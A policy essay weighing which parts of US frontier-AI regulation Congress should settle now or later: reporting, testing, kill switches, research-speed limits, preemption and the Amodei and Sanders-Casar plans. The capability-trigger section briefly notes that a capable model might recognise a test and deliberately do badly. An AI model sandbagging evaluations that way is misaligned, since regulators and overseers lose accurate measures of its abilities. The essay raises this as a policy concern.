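| Colorado's law on high-risk AI | April 2024 | Never | Repealed after 25 |

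The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had no duties for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during negotiations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The EU took more than four years to pass its law and start enforcing it. California took twelve months, but SB 53 reused parts of SB 1047, which the same sponsor had introduced in February 2024. Colorado postponed its law once, then repealed it in May 2026 and passed a narrower one that starts in January 2027 (AI Central, *Free to Build*, 2026).

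OpenAI said in September that it hopes to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If a bill introduced in Congress in January 2027 took as long as New York's, it would take effect in November 2028. OpenAI may well miss that March date, but the bill may also take longer, since Congress has yet to pass any law of this kind.

A slow legislature has a reason to start early, but it will also be slow to fix its mistakes. Its slowness is therefore above all a reason to keep technical details out of a statute, no matter when the statute passes.

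### Reporting and outside testing

Incident reporting should not wait, because officials need the reports to learn anything from postponing the other disputes. It would also take little work. Winter and Bullock describe a federal rule proposed under President Biden that would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department once every few months. None of these companies objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the details and stressed that officials must keep the information secure. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. OpenAI now says that the law should require developers to report publicly on how much AI is speeding up their research.

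A serious objection is that a legal duty may lead developers to write documents for lawyers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi expects developers to file one document and follow another whenever it suits them. This worry applies more to descriptions of safety policy than to incident reports, because an investigator can check whether an agent broke into another company's computers but would find it much harder to show that a company's description of its own caution was insincere.

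Congress could give outside testers access to a model without yet deciding what test result is good enough. Access should not wait, since testers improve their methods mainly by using them. Today's tests are too unreliable to support a pass mark, so that decision can wait.

The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would create an under secretary of commerce who could license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Licences would keep out the least competent assessors, but they would not by themselves stop a developer from picking the most lenient licensed one. It therefore also matters who assigns assessors to developers and who pays them.

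thezvi doubts that a testing duty would change much, because the major developers already test their models and use outside testers too. Without consequences for a bad result, a legal duty might mainly reassure the public. This is a good argument for connecting the tests to a power to block, but a weak one for delay. thezvi also reports that developers have not given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. A statute could require the access and punish evaluators who leak.

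### The power to block a model

Further study could help officials decide when a model is too dangerous, but it would help them much less in deciding who should have the power to stop it. The current default is also poor, because export controls gave the Commerce Department a way to act in June without a public standard or a prompt hearing. Meanwhile, developers' computing contracts make a long halt more expensive. Congress should therefore decide now who can order a halt, how quickly a court reviews the order and when it expires. It should let an agency refine the definition of unacceptable danger as tests improve.

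The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers to maintain a way to suspend or shut down their most advanced systems. Without one, an order to do either would be useless. Congress could pass that requirement without first agreeing on when a system should be suspended or shut down.

The main danger in creating this power is that officials will abuse it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, who objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who would hold the power. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their own proposals because of this danger. They think the Department of Defense used powers meant for use against foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic for its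 position in contract talks.

Yet in June officials could order Anthropic's models offline without a new statute. A new law would protect developers if it replaced these improvised powers with a procedure they could challenge. Le Pogam's objection would be much stronger if the law added another power without removing the old ones.

### Automated AI research

Developers increasingly use AI models to build better models, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Waiting could teach legislators more about this than about any other dispute, since OpenAI, Google and METR should all have better figures within a year. But if METR is right about Anthropic, the company would make about as much progress in that year as it used to make in two. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI also rose 62 percent from September to October, to $2,400 at list prices. And the developer that gained the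 most from automation might pull so far ahead that it had no reason left to accept a limit.

Congress should require measurement now and add a mild limit that expires within a year or so unless legislators renew it. They can decide on a lasting limit once they have the measurements. If the acceleration turns out to be small, the temporary limit will have delayed developers somewhat, and Congress need only let it lapse.

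Deciding exactly what to limit is hard. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's observation that AI companies have for years used models for mundane work such as writing code to filter data. A broad limit would stop useful work that nobody fears, while a narrow one would encourage developers to relabel dangerous work as routine. Outside evaluators working inside the company could catch some of the relabelling, so this limit depends on outside access more than the other rules do.

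### Preemption

The dispute over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws is the best candidate for waiting. State laws already apply in the meantime, and other legislators can see how they work before copying them. A premature federal override would be hard to undo. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a statute that removed state rules without replacing them would probably last a long time. They add that Congress had never overridden nearly all state law on a new technology before deciding how to regulate it, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. They want Congress to override a state duty only when it passes an equivalent federal duty or deliberately decides that nobody should have that duty.

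Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, argues against waiting. Frazier contends that each day Congress does nothing, California's legislature in effect governs AI for 300 million Americans, most of whom could not vote for it, and that state limits on training and testing prevent developers from finding safer methods by experiment. The point about consent is a good one, since developers will seldom build a separate model for California. But state laws so far mostly require disclosure, and New York amended its act to resemble California's.

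Colorado's repeal suggests that states can correct their own errors, and faster than Congress usually does. But as with privacy law, each new state statute passed while Congress waits gives more politicians something to defend, so Congress should act soon after it can agree on federal duties.

### International verification

A treaty that limits frontier AI will have to wait, because neither Washington nor Beijing appears willing to accept inspection. Tools for checking compliance should be developed now, since more efficient methods could gradually make training harder to detect. In September the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a start that Amodei welcomes. The hotline could make an accident less dangerous, but it could not confirm that anyone was obeying a limit, because each government would choose what to disclose.

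Lifland thinks this order of priorities is backwards. He believes that making superintelligence safe would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume development only if that failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. If he is right about the years required, domestic rules alone cannot make the risk small. They could still help with negotiations, because a country that has never inspected its own developers would find it hard to offer inspections to anyone else.

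### Proposals between a full rule and none

Winter and Bullock propose preparing now and leaving most restrictions for later, a plan they call "radical optionality". It includes compulsory reporting and independent audits, and taxpayers would pay nearly all of its cost. The United States could also keep a reserve of private-sector experts for officials to call up in an emergency, and it could write security standards for developers and make compliance a condition of federal contracts. A bipartisan bill would protect employees who report a serious danger even when the company has broken no law.

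This approach would settle the dispute over reporting and much of the dispute over testing, but postpone the disputes over blocking and limits on research. Critics may say that officials with new tools will look for reasons to use them, and Winter and Bullock admit they cannot rule this out. They also accept that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. This is a weakness in the plan, because a well-prepared government could still be arguing after it should have acted.

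Lawmakers can force themselves to revisit a dispute by giving a rule an expiry date. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, notes that states would keep their authority over what happens once a model is in use. If Congress did nothing more, the states would get the rest of their powers back after the three years.

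An expiry date helps whoever wants the law to lapse. States could wait out a temporary override, and developers could wait out a temporary safety duty. Three years is also a long time in this field, about five times as long as OpenAI's agents took to double their success rate on shorter tasks. A three-year limit is still much better than the ten-year moratorium of 2025, which Amodei called "far too blunt an instrument" in an article quoted in Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states* (2025).

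A review date is weaker than an expiry date because it only obliges legislators to look at the rule. An expiry date suits experimental rules, but a review date is better for rules that would be dangerous to lose by accident, such as a ban on retaliating against whistleblowers.

**Capability triggers.** Legislators can also pass a law now that takes effect only when models reach a measured level of ability. They don't have to predict when that will happen, and developers know in advance what they will have to do. Some developers might accept a strict duty more readily while it still seems remote.

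It is hard to choose a measurement that nobody can manipulate. Suppose a waiting period began once a developer's agents could complete half of all two-to-four-hour research tasks alone. OpenAI's figure of 46 percent would fall just short. But that figure depends on which tasks researchers give to agents, so a company could stay below the threshold by giving them harder ones. An agency could use a fixed set of tasks instead, but developers might train on them, and a capable model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly.

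Several measurements would be harder to manipulate than one. A statute could start the duty when any of them crossed its threshold, or on a fixed date if none had. Without the date, the duty might never take effect. If progress had stalled by then, an agency could postpone the duty.

### Three plans for Congress

Amodei's plan of November 30, 2026 has five principles. Developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend that wait. The fifth principle would stop developers from training or using models beyond certain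 levels of capability until safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei's plan would settle whether testing is compulsory and whether the government can block training as well as release. On preemption, he wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He would also keep ordinary liability, so a developer that complied with the law could still owe damages for negligence. The plan leaves open the hardest numbers, the capability levels. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) notes that a qualified agency would set them and that the essay suggests no values.

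During the proposed wait, researchers would keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model lets them work 20 percent faster. They would then take 60 days to do what they could have done in 50, so the wait would delay them by 10 days. If the new model doubled their speed, the delay would be 30 days. The wait therefore delays research most when each model greatly accelerates work on the next, which is when Amodei most wants to slow the process down.

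Even so, a waiting period may not delay AI progress by much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) test the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The estimates are not independent, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his are, but they fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September.

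Lifland would prefer a longer wait and a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research, while Amodei would rather use levels of capability. Computing power is easier to measure, but capability is more closely tied to the danger. The choice between them could wait until a temporary rule has produced a few months of evidence, provided the rule also requires developers to record their computing use.

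Politico had published a very different draft from Anthropic in October. According to The Next Web, evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would have settled who could block a model but made the power hard to use, since officials may be unable to prove that a disaster is close until it is too late to prevent it. But if Anthropic's account of June's order is right, a hearing beforehand would have exposed the weak evidence behind it. The Frontier Act also refers to imminent catastrophic risk but would let the commerce secretary act.

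Critics of the draft also disliked its limits on state law, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording. Amodei's plan, which came six weeks later, is closer to the critics' position on all three points. A company's lobbyists may still ask for less than its chief executive does in an essay, so the bill Anthropic supports in the new Congress will be better evidence of what it wants.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. A summary quoted by WLRN defines superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the government. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development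 and create a federal department for AI.

A ban on training superintelligent models would remove the need to argue about who may train them, or about waiting periods and pass marks for the systems it covers. Legislators would still have to decide how to recognise a banned system before anyone had finished building it. The definition doesn't make this easy, because models already outperform most people at some kinds of intellectual work but not others, and it is unclear how many kinds would count. The ban would also apply only in the United States, so the dispute over verification would become more urgent.

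Supporters of a simple ban can reply that a small chance of permanently losing control justifies a blunt rule, and that companies would find it harder to weaken than a set of thresholds. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Casar responds to Amodei that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Casar has also made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would face the same problem of separating dangerous automation from ordinary tools.

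Trump could veto any of these plans. In September he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67, so even a united party might need as many as 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches, which are among the measures with the least to gain from waiting, could get that many votes. A ban probably cannot pass over a veto, nor could a strong speed limit unless opinion in Congress changes a lot.

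### Reasons to hold back

Le Pogam also fears that large developers will write rules that keep out competitors, because only they can afford the lawyers. The concern is reasonable, even though the proposals aim mostly at companies with large revenues or frontier models. A startup that grew past the threshold would take on every duty at once, while the established developers would already know the regulators well. Anthropic's October draft shows how a company can ask for regulation on terms that suit it. But waiting doesn't reliably prevent regulatory capture, since the same companies may be richer when Congress acts. Small developers would gain more from duties that increased gradually with size, and from published records of who lobbied for each clause, than from delay.

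Competition with China is a stronger reason to avoid long delays. Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a 60-day wait delayed American progress by 126 days and Chinese developers did not slow down, it would use up between a third and about two-thirds of that lead. The loss could be smaller if Chinese companies learn from American models, because slower American progress would then slow them too.

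Incident reports and outside tests would barely reduce America's lead over China. Theft could eliminate that lead, however quickly American companies worked. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing models from American developers. Anyone worried about China therefore has good reason to support early security rules, even if they oppose limits on the speed of AI development.

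Opponents are also right that thresholds go out of date. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which seemed sensible in the summer of 2024. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. Winter and Bullock point out that DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and equipment, but R1 might still have fallen outside the bill's definition, and changing the definition would have required another bill.

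Earlier versions of SB 1047 let officials update the definition. The sponsors probably added the fixed sum to reassure startups that the law would never apply to them. It is therefore hard to set a threshold that both gives companies certainty and keeps up with the technology. Selecting companies by revenue avoids some of the problem, though a small company could build a dangerous model before it had many customers.

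The EU AI Act has a similar difficulty. Its AI Office can adjust many details, but the statute regulates models rather than the companies that make them. When a developer modifies a model, it is often unclear whether the result counts as a new model, which would bring a new set of duties.

Winter and Bullock would let an agency supervised by elected politicians define frontier models. Colorado Politics' *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (2026), an opinion article that opposes broad regulation, likewise argues that Congress should set lasting principles and leave the tests to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, because legislators cannot write technical requirements quickly enough. Delegation gives unelected officials a lot of influence over an important industry. Congress could limit that influence by requiring the agency to publish its reasons for each change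 and by giving itself a short period to reject it.
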